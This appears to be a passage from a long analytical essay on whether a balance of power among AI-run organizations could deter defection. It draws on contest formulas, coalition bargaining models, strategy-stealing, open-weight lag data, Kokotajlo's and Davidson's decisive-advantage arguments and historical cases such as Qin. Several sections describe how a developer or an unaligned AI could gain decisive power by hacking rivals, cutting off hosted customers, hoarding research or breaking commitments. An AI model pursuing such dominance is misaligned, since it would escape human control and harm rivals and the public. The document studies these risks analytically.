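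Rivals also have to combine their forces, not merely resist at the same time. With several separate parties, the formula makes each one's share its own F^m divided by the sum of everyone's F^m. At m = 2, five rivals that each fight alone leave the defector with 9/14, or 64 per cent, which is nearly as bad for them as if only two had formed an alliance. Two separate rivals of strength 2.5 would hold it to 42 per cent, and a single rival of strength 5 to 26 per cent. Above m = 1, dividing the same force among more rivals weakens them unless they can act as one. Below m = 1, divided rivals do better than united ones, and at m = 1 the division makes no difference.

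Whether a rival joins the resistance depends on how much it loses by joining. Suppose each rival loses 100 if the defector wins, whether or not it resists, and loses 12 by joining. At m = 2, the fourth rival to join cuts the defector's chance of winning from 50 to 36 per cent. This lowers the rival's expected loss from a defector's win by 14, which is more than 12, so it joins. A fifth would cut the chance from 36 to 26 per cent, saving itself only about 9.5 on average, so it stays out. Political scientists call this *buck-passing*, leaving others to resist a threat.

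But there is a second stable outcome, in which nobody joins. A rival that resists alone cuts the defector's chance of success only from 100 to 90 per cent, so it gains 10 but loses 12 by resisting. Each rival would join if three others did, but none would go first. If joining meant a loss of 9 instead of 12, all five would join whatever they expected the others to do. Small changes in the loss from joining can therefore matter more than fairly large changes in strength, and an agreement made in advance can matter more than either.

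Losing a single ally can also be enough to tempt the defector. With the earlier figures and a lasting prize worth 50, rivals can tolerate at most a 30 per cent chance of escape before defection becomes tempting. At m = 2, the chance of escape is 26 per cent if all five rivals join and 36 per cent if one stays out.

The same limits show roughly how equal the organizations must be for the argument to hold. Assume that all the rivals have discovered the defection and join against it. To hold the defector's chance to 30 per cent at m = 2, they together need about 1.5 times its force, so a single organization could safely hold up to two fifths of the total. With the prize of 10,000, the limit on the defector's chance is 0.0015, and the rivals need about 26 times its force. No organization could then hold more than about one part in 27 of the total, which is far more equality than any concentrated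 industry has.

High decisiveness helps the rivals here. They need only about 5 times the defector's force to meet the strict limit at m = 4, compared with more than 660 times at m = 1. A decisive contest hurts the weaker side, which is the defector when it faces a complete coalition. But a high m also magnifies the effect of any failure to join, as the last column of the table shows. These figures also stretch the formula, which nobody has tested on contests where one side has a one-in-660 chance of winning.

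### Half of everything

The contest formula leaves out how strategists bargain over their willingness to join, which political scientists have modelled directly. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assume that leaders want more resources but restrain that desire so that their country survives. In a later paper, *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, they ask whether competition and self-interest alone can keep every state sovereign when no outside party enforces agreements. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose developed the theory into a book in 1989.

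In the basic setting, states can divide and transfer resources, and any coalition with more than half of the total can defeat everyone else. A single state with more than half can therefore take everything. A state with exactly half is safe because the others combined can only match it, but it cannot defeat them all either.

Among three states with 40, 35 and 25 units, any two hold a majority and could divide up the third. If the two larger states threaten the smallest, it can survive with 15 units by giving the other 10 to the largest, which then holds exactly half the total. The largest state has little reason to refuse, because it gains 10 units without a fight. If it joined the attack instead, its partner might seize most of the spoils, pass the halfway mark and turn on it.

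This resembles the safety expected under the balance-of-power argument, but the threat still made the largest state a quarter richer, and the other states could not take the gain back. Ordeshook and colleagues say a system has *system stability* when no state faces a possible loss of sovereignty, and *resource stability* when the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies do better than others. The three states have system stability but not resource stability. In the terms used earlier, rivals have made aggression survivable but not unprofitable.

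Small states can fare worse. With holdings of 35, 32, 30 and 3, any two of the larger three already have a majority, so no coalition needs the state with 3. Its resources are also too small to lift any other state to half, so it has nothing to offer in exchange for its safety. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, a later paper that simulates such systems, describes stability in these models as a condition in which "each and every state in the system can guarantee its own continued existence". By that standard the four-state system is unstable, even though its three main powers are closely matched. The same could happen in a field with three leading AI developers and several small ones. The leaders might keep one another honest in their dealings with each other while each cheats the small developers.

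Several of the assumptions fit AI-run organizations poorly. The rule that a bare majority always wins is the limit of the contest formula as m grows. At m = 2, an organization with 45 per cent of all force still wins 40 per cent of the time against everyone else combined, and one with 55 per cent wins 60 per cent of the time, so the odds change only gradually around the halfway mark. The examples above also assume that everyone knows how strong each side is and that war uses up no resources. The 1989 book adds economic growth, preventive war, geography and the resources used up by war, and finds a conflict between the role of a balancer and that of a central power.

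Transfers also differ between states and AI developers. A state that gives up territory becomes weaker by the amount it gives, whereas a developer that appeases an attacker with a copy of its model loses only relative strength. Computing hardware is more like territory, which suggests that these bargaining models apply better to chips than to software.

### Copying the strongest player

Another argument, called strategy-stealing, is that parity can maintain itself without any coalition. The name comes from a mathematical proof about noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts a player. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make an arbitrary move and then use that strategy too. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

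*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) extends the idea from games to competition over the future. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with those of humans) could use to gain influence, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence means things like money, computing power and political position, which are useful for almost any later purpose. If the assumption holds, a group that starts with a fifth of the world's resources can end with roughly a fifth, because it can do whatever works for the others.

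In the contest formula, organizations keep their shares when m = 1. When m is higher, an organization of strength 1 falls behind a defector of strength 3 even if it copies every move. The assumption accounts for this by comparing groups of similar size. But three rivals of strength 1 would have to act together as smoothly as a single organization to match that defector, so the problem of joining arises again.

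Christiano uses the assumption as a premise in arguments about whether an AI design would turn out acceptably, and he accepts that it can fail. People may care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does, and so invest less in influencing it. He thinks this gives the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. The researcher Wei Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could mean humanity loses much of the universe's potential value. In the same discussion, Christiano said that people may also hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time, which would increase the AI's share of influence without any contest. He thought this failure probably belonged in his essay.

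Wei Dai's main objection is that an AI system that defers to its human overseers will repeat some of their mistakes, and that the overseers may not understand a subtle strategy found by a rival's unsupervised system well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that the overseers do not need to follow each step. They can ask their system to acquire flexible influence and keep it under their control, and the system would be as good as an unaligned one at judging which resources are worth having. Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writings had described obedient systems as doing much narrower tasks, such as arranging an appointment or fixing a bug. Christiano said those descriptions applied to a step in training and that the system people finally use would be more capable, but the two did not settle the matter.

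How much the objection matters probably depends on how fast the contest moves. If rivals are building data centres over several years, a supervised organization has time to study what a competitor does and copy it. If the contest lasts a weekend, a company whose staff approve each major action will be slower than one whose staff do not, even when both have the same models and chips. Wei Dai also raised the possibility that acting early is critical, in which case copying a strategy later brings less.

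Honest rivals may also have promised not to use the strategy that gives a defector its advantage. Suppose the cloud company breaks into its competitors' networks. A competitor could copy it by breaking into someone else's, but it would then be a defector too, and the flaw that allowed the first attack may already be fixed. If a developer instead exceeds a treaty's cap on computing power, the others can remove its advantage and keep their share of influence by exceeding the cap as well, but doing so destroys the commitment they wanted to protect.

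### Equal in what?

The formulas treat force as one quantity, but an AI-run organization has several kinds of strength and may lead in one while trailing in another. Which kind matters depends on how the organization defects.

For a break-in, the quality of the model may matter most, since a better model can find flaws that a worse one misses. Rivals can suddenly become equal in model quality if somebody publishes or steals the leading model. But the number of copies each can run still depends on its chips. If two companies have the same model and one has ten times the computing power, it can run about ten times as many copies to find or fix flaws.

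Money can buy chips, staff and access to models, but this takes time. A rich rival with no spare data centres is weak in a contest that lasts a month, even if it would be strong in one that lasts three years. Weapons matter if the dispute turns violent, and almost no company could defend itself against the state in which its buildings stand. Even a government with mediocre AI could cut the power to a superior data centre on its territory.

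A lead in any one resource matters only to the extent that it adds to force. If quadrupling its computing power only doubles an organization's force, then at m = 2 a fourfold lead in computing power gives it an 80 per cent chance of winning, compared with 94 per cent for a fourfold lead in force. The effective decisiveness of computing power is then 1 rather than 2. When returns diminish like this, rivals can have quite unequal numbers of chips and still be close to parity in force. The opposite happens when a small improvement in a model lets it do something it couldn't do before, such as run a whole attack unaided. A 10 per cent lead on a test could then produce a lead in force of far more than 10 per cent.

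For this reason, rules that equalize one resource may do less than they seem to. A treaty that caps computing power makes better algorithms more valuable to whoever finds them. The caps on test scores in the paper on hardware guarantees more directly limit the abilities that decide a contest, if the tests measure those abilities. The paper's mutual veto over chips does not change differences in strength.

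Access to rivals' systems is the hardest kind of strength to include in a measure of parity. An organization may run the servers its rivals work on, write the software that guards their networks, or hold the keys to their stored data. Suppose a cloud company has 10 per cent of the field's computing power and its rivals have the other 90 per cent. If force is proportional to computing power and m = 2, the company has about a 1 per cent chance against all of them together. But if it hosts rivals that have 60 per cent of the field's computing power and can shut them out at the start, it faces only the remaining 30 per cent, and its chance rises to 10 per cent.

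## Does a small lead stay small when AI speeds up AI research?

The contest formula needs a ratio of forces, but people in the AI field usually describe a lead in months. To convert one into the other, suppose that capability doubles every d months and that the follower travels the same path as the leader, L months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d).

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
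|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

A company four months ahead of a single follower is about 1.26 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. If force rose in proportion to capability, the leader's chance of winning at a decisiveness (m) of 2 would be 61 per cent with yearly doubling and 99.6 per cent with monthly doubling.

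Doubling times could get far shorter if AI systems do much of the research that produces the next ones. Better systems would find improvements sooner, and those improvements would make them better still. In the extreme case, called an *intelligence explosion*, each round of improvement comes faster than the one before.

A model twice as capable as its rival may give its owner much more or much less than twice the power. Suppose the leader's model can finish tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the follower's can finish only those that take up to four. If nine tenths of a company's work consists of tasks shorter than four hours, both models can do that part, and the leader's model has an advantage in at most the remaining tenth. But if breaking into a certain network is a single six-hour task, only the leader's model can do it. Benchmark scores are even harder to interpret as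 ratios, because most have no natural zero. A model that scores 160 on an index isn't necessarily a third better than one that scores 120, just as a day at 20°C isn't twice as warm as a day at 10°C.

A lead in capability, like a lead in chips, matters only to the extent that it adds to force. It probably adds quite different amounts in a price war and in a cyberattack, so the same four-month lead could matter little in one and decide the other.

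### How far apart are developers now?

The best regular measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which their developers keep on their own servers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models on this index by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points.

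The lag is longer for some abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that the top open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The cyber lag matters more because a single defection might gain the most in that field. If cyber capability doubled every four months, a lag of six and a half months would make the best closed models about three times as capable as the best open-weight ones.

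How a lag is calculated also matters. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) took each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as of June 2026 and looked up when a closed model had first reached it. GLM-5.2, with 51 points, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, had 60 points. This method measures how long ago the leaders passed the follower's present position. That is a good guide to how long the follower needs to reach the leaders' present position only if it can advance as fast as they did. After a sudden jump at the frontier, it could need much longer.

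These figures don't measure the gaps between the leading closed developers, who would be one another's main rivals in most versions of the balance-of-power argument. But any of them whose best model beats the best open-weight model trails the leader by less than the open-weight lag. On public evidence, the leading few are probably within a few months of each other, though a lead that short may or may not mean a small difference in power.

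Public evidence covers only the models that developers have released or let others test. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in May. A follower finishes an equally good one in August and releases it in September. The public lag is four months, but the true lag is seven. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is 3.4 times as capable as the follower, rather than twice as capable, as the public lag would suggest. The two lags differ only when one developer holds its models back longer than the other.

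Leading AI companies may hold models back longer as AI takes over more research. A model that speeds up its owner's work is worth more in-house than one that only answers customers' questions, and keeping it private stops competitors from training on its outputs. The lag between companies' public models might therefore reflect the true gap least reliably when that gap matters most. Kokotajlo expected something like this in 2019. In his scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the speed-up, funded by investors or governments, while still using everyone else's published research.

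### Hoarded ideas and borrowed ones

Kokotajlo used that scenario to argue that gradual progress could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He started with the history of war, applying the Elo ratings used in chess to countries. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 per cent of the time. He claimed that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have been at least 400 points ahead of the entire world of 30 years before. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once iron-hulled steamships arrived. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, he wrote, the newer ones could keep shooting down the older ones until they ran out of ammunition.

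He admitted he was no historian, and the battles are imaginary. But if a 30-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes ten to a hundred times faster, as Christiano forecasts, a project would need a lead of between a little under four months and three years. The shorter lead is about equal to the current open-weight lag.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the usual objection that no single project could out-innovate the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project makes discoveries, either publishes or hoards them, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the largest hoard is therefore ahead of every other project, even if the others together discover far more.

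He also thought a project could keep its discoveries secret for long enough. Spies and leakers are human, so they would not become a hundred times faster just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. A project also would not have to sell its discoveries to survive, since DeepMind was losing roughly a billion dollars a year and its parent company covered the losses.

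Other projects could respond by uniting and withholding their research from the hoarder. Kokotajlo replied that this would be harder than an embargo on goods, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive strategic advantage. This second reply concedes the point about deterrence, though, because the balance-of-power argument depends on a coalition stronger than any defector.

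In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a follower gains 100 ideas a year and is 300 ideas behind, so it needs three years to reach the leader's present position. Then research speeds up tenfold. The leader now gains 1,000 ideas a year and keeps 100 of them secret, so the follower gains only the other 900. After a year the leader is 400 ideas ahead, but its lead in time has shrunk from three years to a little over five months.

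Kokotajlo's illustration was two cars accelerating onto a motorway, one entering the slip road three seconds behind the other. If each relies on its own engine, the second car will still be three seconds behind at full speed, although the distance between them will have grown. If a strong wind pushing both cars provides most of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks a lot.

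When AI speeds up AI research, whether a small lead stays small depends largely on how much of the faster progress is public. If capability doubles every d months, a developer with a lead of L months is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival, so a four-month lead with a four-month doubling time makes it twice as capable. Suppose the doubling time then falls to one month. If the speed-up comes from research that everyone can use, the lead also shrinks to about a month, and the leader remains about twice as capable. If each developer's own AI systems do the research in-house and nobody shares the results, the lead stays at four months and the leader becomes sixteen times as capable.

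The correction is somewhat less reassuring than it sounds, because the time between leader and follower shrinks but the leader does not become weaker relative to the follower. A reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo said "maybe", and called his own model a bit janky. Under the simple formula the reader is right, because the ability to dominate depends on how many doublings the leader is ahead. Shared progress stops a modest lead from growing into a dominant one, but closing that lead requires something else.

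In his revised view, Kokotajlo saw a strong automatic force that makes a decisive strategic advantage unlikely to the extent that progress is spread over many projects. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if somebody could keep it, and that this would probably be possible if a single corporation did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a speed-up lasting several years. Paul Christiano, whose forecast he had started from, agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government if it could use its technology to help it take over the government through lobbying and activism.

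Epoch's figures allow a weak test. If AI is already speeding up research and most of the results are public, the open-weight lag should be getting shorter in months. Between the two estimates, it grew from three months to four, and from about 7 index points to 8. This small increase runs against the expectation that parity will persist without intervention. But the estimates are averages over different periods, and the release date of one strong model could produce a change this small. The figures also don't separate the effect of AI-driven research from that of chips, money or talent. Up to late 2026, they show no sign that open-weight models are falling further behind the frontier or catching up.

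### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also turn a lead into dominance without a secret breakthrough, by growing faster than all the others until they have little power by comparison. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative and tentative.

Economies have lately grown roughly exponentially. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at 3 per cent a year, it will still be eight times the size in a century. Davidson's first argument is that AI could break this pattern by letting countries turn output into workers. They could use AI systems and robots to produce more output, then spend it on more AI systems and robots. Growth may then become *superexponential*, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson notes that most economists do not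 expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

He illustrates this with a formula in which an economy of initial size Y₀ has reached

Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

after t years, where k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is then proportional to the size of the economy. Suppose one bloc starts with an output of 60 and grows at 3 per cent a year, while another starts at 40 and grows at 2 per cent. After 30 years they have 600 and 100, so a ratio of 1.5 has become 6. Three years later the ratio is about 51. The formula reaches infinity soon afterwards, so it can describe only a limited stretch before physical limits take over.

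Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with each other grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to grow alone, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to begin with. He thinks a leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share of 25 per cent can't rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

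A leader with more than half would still depend on foreign suppliers. Nobody makes advanced chips alone, and a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third. Davidson thinks a determined leader could accept this loss, since an economy that doubles every year or faster would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get trade terms that preserve its lead.

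Davidson finds it much harder to answer the objection that the leader's technology would spread to others. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power used to run it, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of a model they buy access to, and they can take apart robots they buy. The leading country's companies would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by advising, say, German manufacturers, and the new robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Davidson can imagine this happening if a small group seized power in the leading country, or if a bloc of democracies tried to outgrow authoritarian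 rivals by extending today's export controls on chips.

How well a rival can copy the leader's technology depends on how good its own AI systems are. Kokotajlo's point about spies working at human speed also applies to engineers. If AI systems in one country design machines at a hundred times the normal speed, and human engineers elsewhere need a year to copy one, the copy is a hundred years of normal progress out of date when it appears. But if the copiers have AI systems nearly as good as the leader's, copying should speed up at least as much as design does, because a copier starts with a finished product to study. A rival whose systems are six months behind can probably still copy during a slow speed-up, but in an intelligence explosion six months might make it hopelessly slow. Key suppliers have some leverage in either case. The only maker of an essential chipmaking machine can demand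 a large share of the leader's profits, or wait and sell to the runner-up.

Davidson also considers whether the members of a winning bloc would fear one another. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. Parties that foresee this might all prefer that nobody start. He doubts that this fear would stop a single country, whose government can prevent its own regions from breaking away, or a bloc united by a strong ideology.

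His second argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controls the rest would have vastly more energy than any economy today. If a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim only 60 per cent of the new resources, shares would not change. But if early arrivals can claim nearly everything, that country could gain almost total control. Even without an advantage for early arrivals, a country that temporarily held 90 per cent of output could make its lead permanent by claiming 90 per cent of the solar system before others caught up.

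A single company would find it much harder to overtake the rest of the world. In Davidson's example, a company gets a monopoly on frontier AI and buys $1 trillion worth of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion worth. To overtake the rest of the world within nine months, before it loses the monopoly, the company would have to double its stock every month. Davidson called this unlikely because he had estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AI matches humans at most work. In a later note, he said the scenario was more plausible if the company had already gone through an explosion in software progress.

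The leader in these scenarios need not defect, which is a problem for the balance-of-power argument. The first of the argument's three steps is for rivals to detect a defection, but a leader that trades, invests and explores may break no commitment that others relied on, leaving them nothing to detect. By the time it does break its word, it may be too strong for anyone to punish. To prevent this, rivals would have to act against an honest organization merely for growing.

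### When catching up is faster than pulling ahead

Davidson leaves open how strong diffusion is. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models when diffusion is strong enough to offset an early lead. Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* as an early lead that reinforces itself, so that the income gap keeps widening and the follower's feasible policies cannot restore the balance in time.

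The model has one leader and one follower and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI technology, how widely they have deployed it, and the hardware available to run it. These gaps narrow as the follower copies technology, the leader's markets become saturated, and other countries build chip factories. They widen because the leader learns from using its AI, better AI is worth using more widely, and higher income pays for more hardware. The leader gets an initial advantage of 3 to 24 months. After that fades, whether the gaps widen or narrow depends on which forces are stronger.

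When there is plenty of hardware, the two sides settle into one of two regimes. Leave aside for now the possibility that better AI directly speeds up AI research. The gap then widens if

(learning from use) × (extra use from better technology) > (catch-up in technology) × (catch-up in deployment).

For example, suppose each gap would close at a rate of 0.2 a year if left alone, halving in about three and a half years. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both strengths on the left are 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the leader's advantage fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the advantage grows, even though the follower keeps copying. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

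A shortage of hardware might seem to protect the follower, because the leader cannot use its better models as widely as it would like. In the model it can do the opposite. The leader spends its higher income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more. With hardware scarce and investment quick to respond, the gap widens if

(learning from use) × (reinvestment) > (catch-up in technology) × (catch-up in hardware − reinvestment).

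Reinvestment here means how strongly extra income feeds into hardware. With both catch-up rates at 0.2 again, learning has to exceed 0.6 for the gap to widen if reinvestment is 0.05, but only 0.2 if reinvestment is 0.1. A slightly richer country that spends heavily on data centres could therefore pull away even if its rival can copy its models fairly freely.

The third mechanism would come from an intelligence explosion. If a lead in technology directly speeds up the leader's research by more than the follower gains from copying, the technology gap grows without any other feedback.

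Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations over 20 years. About half ended with the leader's income a hundred times the follower's, while a little over a fifth returned towards parity. In the rest, the gap was still widening, but the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher at the end. The length of the head start made almost no difference to whether the sides converged, but it considerably affected how far apart they ended up. When investment responded quickly, the share of simulations reaching a hundredfold gap rose from 46 per cent with a 3-month head start to 62 per cent with a 24-month one.

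These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for his inputs, so they are not probabilities. A technology lead reinforced itself in 96 per cent of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap. But Sytsma drew the strength of that effect uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of all the simulations started with a positive value. He calculated the upper end of that range by assuming, among other things, that a quarter of the leader's speed-up in software would survive copying by rivals, which is close to assuming an answer to the question at issue. He chose ranges from 0 to 1 for learning from use and its effect on deployment, and he says that neither has any empirical precedent.

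The model also assumes that catching up does not get easier as the gap widens. A follower that is far behind usually has more to copy, and Sytsma notes that if the model allowed for this, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever. In his summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he adds that the paper measures income rather than military or geopolitical power, and that it leaves out alliances and third parties. Leaving out alliances is a serious omission when there are many rivals, because a follower that is losing on its own might hold its position by pooling hardware with others.

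In the model, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years when technology reinforced itself, with some cases as short as three, and about 14.5 years when it did not. Policies that limited the leader's chips, research and investment could still change the outcome after its income had reached five times the follower's, but mostly when technology did not reinforce itself. The strongest version of these policies prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of those cases, compared with 12 per cent where technology reinforced itself. Rivals that want to respond would need to know which mechanism they face, and they could not tell from the income gap alone.

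### Sharing by law

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, worries about the same two forces without a formal model. He claims economies of scale are rising while the diffusion of control is falling. Large organizations used to lose some of their advantage as others learned to copy them, but he thinks this now happens less, so he proposes mandating diffusion.

This is consistent with Davidson's expectation of a lot of diffusion by default, because a product can spread without control over it spreading too. The German manufacturer in Davidson's example might run a factory full of excellent robots but depend on an AI system in an American data centre for every improvement. If the American company cut off access, the manufacturer could neither repair nor redesign its robots. It would be using frontier technology but would add very little to the force opposing a defector.

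Rules that spread control could require a leader to publish its methods after a certain time, license them to competitors, or let customers move their data and models elsewhere. In Sytsma's model, such rules would raise the rate of catch-up in technology. If the two widening forces are each 0.3 and catch-up in deployment is 0.2, catch-up in technology would have to exceed 0.45 for the sides to converge, which means halving the technology gap about every year and a half instead of every three and a half. If AI also speeds up the leader's research directly, sharing would have to be faster still, and sharing methods would not give competitors more chips.

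Mandated diffusion has drawbacks for the people it is meant to protect. A company that must hand over its discoveries after six months has less reason to fund them, though it may still invest if a six-month lead is profitable enough. A developer who shares a model that can find software flaws also helps people who want to exploit them, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want strong models kept away from terrorists. Sharing only with vetted competitors reduces this risk but does not help smaller organizations.

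A government also has to enforce the rule, which it can normally do only within its own borders. If one country requires its companies to publish and another does not, the second can use all of the first's discoveries and keep its own secret. In Kokotajlo's model of hoarding, that puts the second country ahead. A mandate shared by several countries would avoid this, but it would be another commitment that a leader could gain by breaking, and a hidden training method is among the hardest things for the others to detect.

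## Do states act in time against one that pulls ahead?

Waltz thought states that feared a rival's growth would generally act while they still could, because each state wants to survive. Much of the evidence for his view comes from Europe since about 1500, where no state conquered all the others. But scholars developed the theory to explain Europe, so Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth argue in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007) that a fair test has to use other places and periods.

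### Eight tests outside modern Europe

Their group of historians and political scientists wrote eight case studies, including studies of Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities that faced Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check a state that might come to dominate the whole system. Alliances made for that purpose counted, as did building up an army or copying the leader's methods. Allying with the strongest empire against a local enemy did not count, because it helped the empire. They asked separately whether states tried to balance and whether they succeeded, because a serious effort might fail for reasons outside the theory.

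In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined cases spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency toward balance. In these cases, a single state repeatedly came to dominate most of the others.

Kaufman and colleagues explain the differences between systems largely by factors that Waltz's theory leaves out. One is how well a conqueror can govern what it takes, which determines whether each conquest drains its resources or adds resources for the next. Another is whether new powers enter from outside, as Russia and the United States did in Europe. Geography had no consistent effect in their cases. Mountains may have kept Greece divided, but they did not stop the Medes from uniting Iran.

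Both explanations also apply to AI-run organizations. An organization that seized a competitor's data centre could probably use the chips quickly, because it already runs similar ones, so conquest might be unusually profitable for it. Newcomers could restore the balance, but only if they can still afford to enter.

Eight cases show that a wish to survive is not enough to make balancing succeed. Because researchers picked the cases for their variety, we cannot use them to estimate how often balancing fails.

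### How Qin beat six rivals

Balancing worked in ancient China for a long time before it failed. From 656 BC a group of independent states fought one another, exchanged envoys and made alliances. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* describes six failed attempts to dominate the group, made by five states over more than three centuries. The state of Qi tried twice, in different eras.

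Qin, in the far west, was one of the weaker powers when it began a series of reforms in 356 BC, most of them adapted from its rivals. It replaced nobles with appointed officials, whose authority extended down to individual households. It gave land to registered men, taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence, and conscripted them. Before the reforms, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and it won 47 of those 51. Its rivals responded with an alliance only eight times, and Qin defeated or broke up five of the eight.

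The six rivals fought each other in 27 of the period's 95 wars, and Qin often invaded one of them while it was fighting another.

Qin also broke its promises. In 312 BC its king offered the state of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is roughly half a kilometre) if Chu would abandon its alliance with Qi. Chu did so but received only 6 *li*. Its furious king launched two badly planned campaigns in revenge, while Qi looked on. Chu lost both, along with 600 *li* of its own land and two cities. Chu had detected the betrayal immediately and was eager to punish it, but the false promise had already led it to give up the ally it needed to punish Qin effectively.

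For decades, Qi looked more dangerous than Qin, which did not catch up until about 288 BC. In 284 Qin joined the alliance that crushed Qi. Hui thinks the other states did not all see Qin as the main threat until then, and by that time most of them were badly weakened. By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system. If Qin began to rise in 356 and became very hard to stop in 257, then 72 of those 99 years passed before its rivals recognized the danger.

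Even then the outcome was undecided. In 247 BC an alliance under a single commander drove Qin back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials at the court of Wei, the commander's home state, to spread a rumour that he wanted the throne. The king dismissed him and the alliance dissolved. Between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered all six states, one after another.

Qi Haixia, in *Balancing in Ancient China*, puts more weight on how Qin appeared to others. In this account, states of the period accepted that a great power might lose cities, but thought that annexing all of its territory broke a basic rule. The states of Wei and Qi met fierce resistance when they broke this rule, while Qin, which took land piece by piece until it was far stronger than the rest, met half-hearted resistance.

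Qi Haixia lists eleven balancing efforts between 353 and 241 BC. All three against Wei or Qi succeeded, compared with four of the eight against Qin, and those four checked Qin only temporarily. Across all eleven, coalitions succeeded in four of the five cases where the target had violently annexed a large state, and in three of the six where it had not. This is consistent with such annexations making balancing more likely to succeed, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

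This evidence tests the argument about defection more directly than most, because it concerns a broken rule and not only growing strength. It gives some reason to think that rivals will leave an honest leader alone. But it also suggests that a patient defector could avoid punishment by keeping each defection small. Rivals might then lose even if they limited the gain from every defection. For example, an organization that starts with 10 per cent of all force and adds 5 per cent to its own strength with each defection would hold half of the total after 33 defections.

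Stopping most attempts at domination is not enough either, since only one has to succeed. If each attempt has an independent one-in-seven chance of success, the chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeds is about 66 per cent.

### Land powers and sea powers

European states seem to have balanced more reliably. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that great powers systematically formed coalitions against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against leading land powers that were weaker. If AI-run organizations behaved the same way, they would tolerate a moderate lead and respond only when the leader was near dominance. That would spare most honest leaders, but it would leave rivals little time to respond if the leader rose quickly at the end.

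Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined five centuries of coalitions and found that states balanced against the leading power much less often in the global maritime system than in Europe. As power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, while alliances with it became more frequent and larger. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

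A leading AI company may look more like a sea power than a land power. It sells services around the world, and its customers gain from its strength as long as it treats them well, so they might side with it just as it becomes able to harm them. A trading company with a large navy cannot easily occupy a continent, but a cloud company would not need to invade its customers to harm them, because it already runs their computers.

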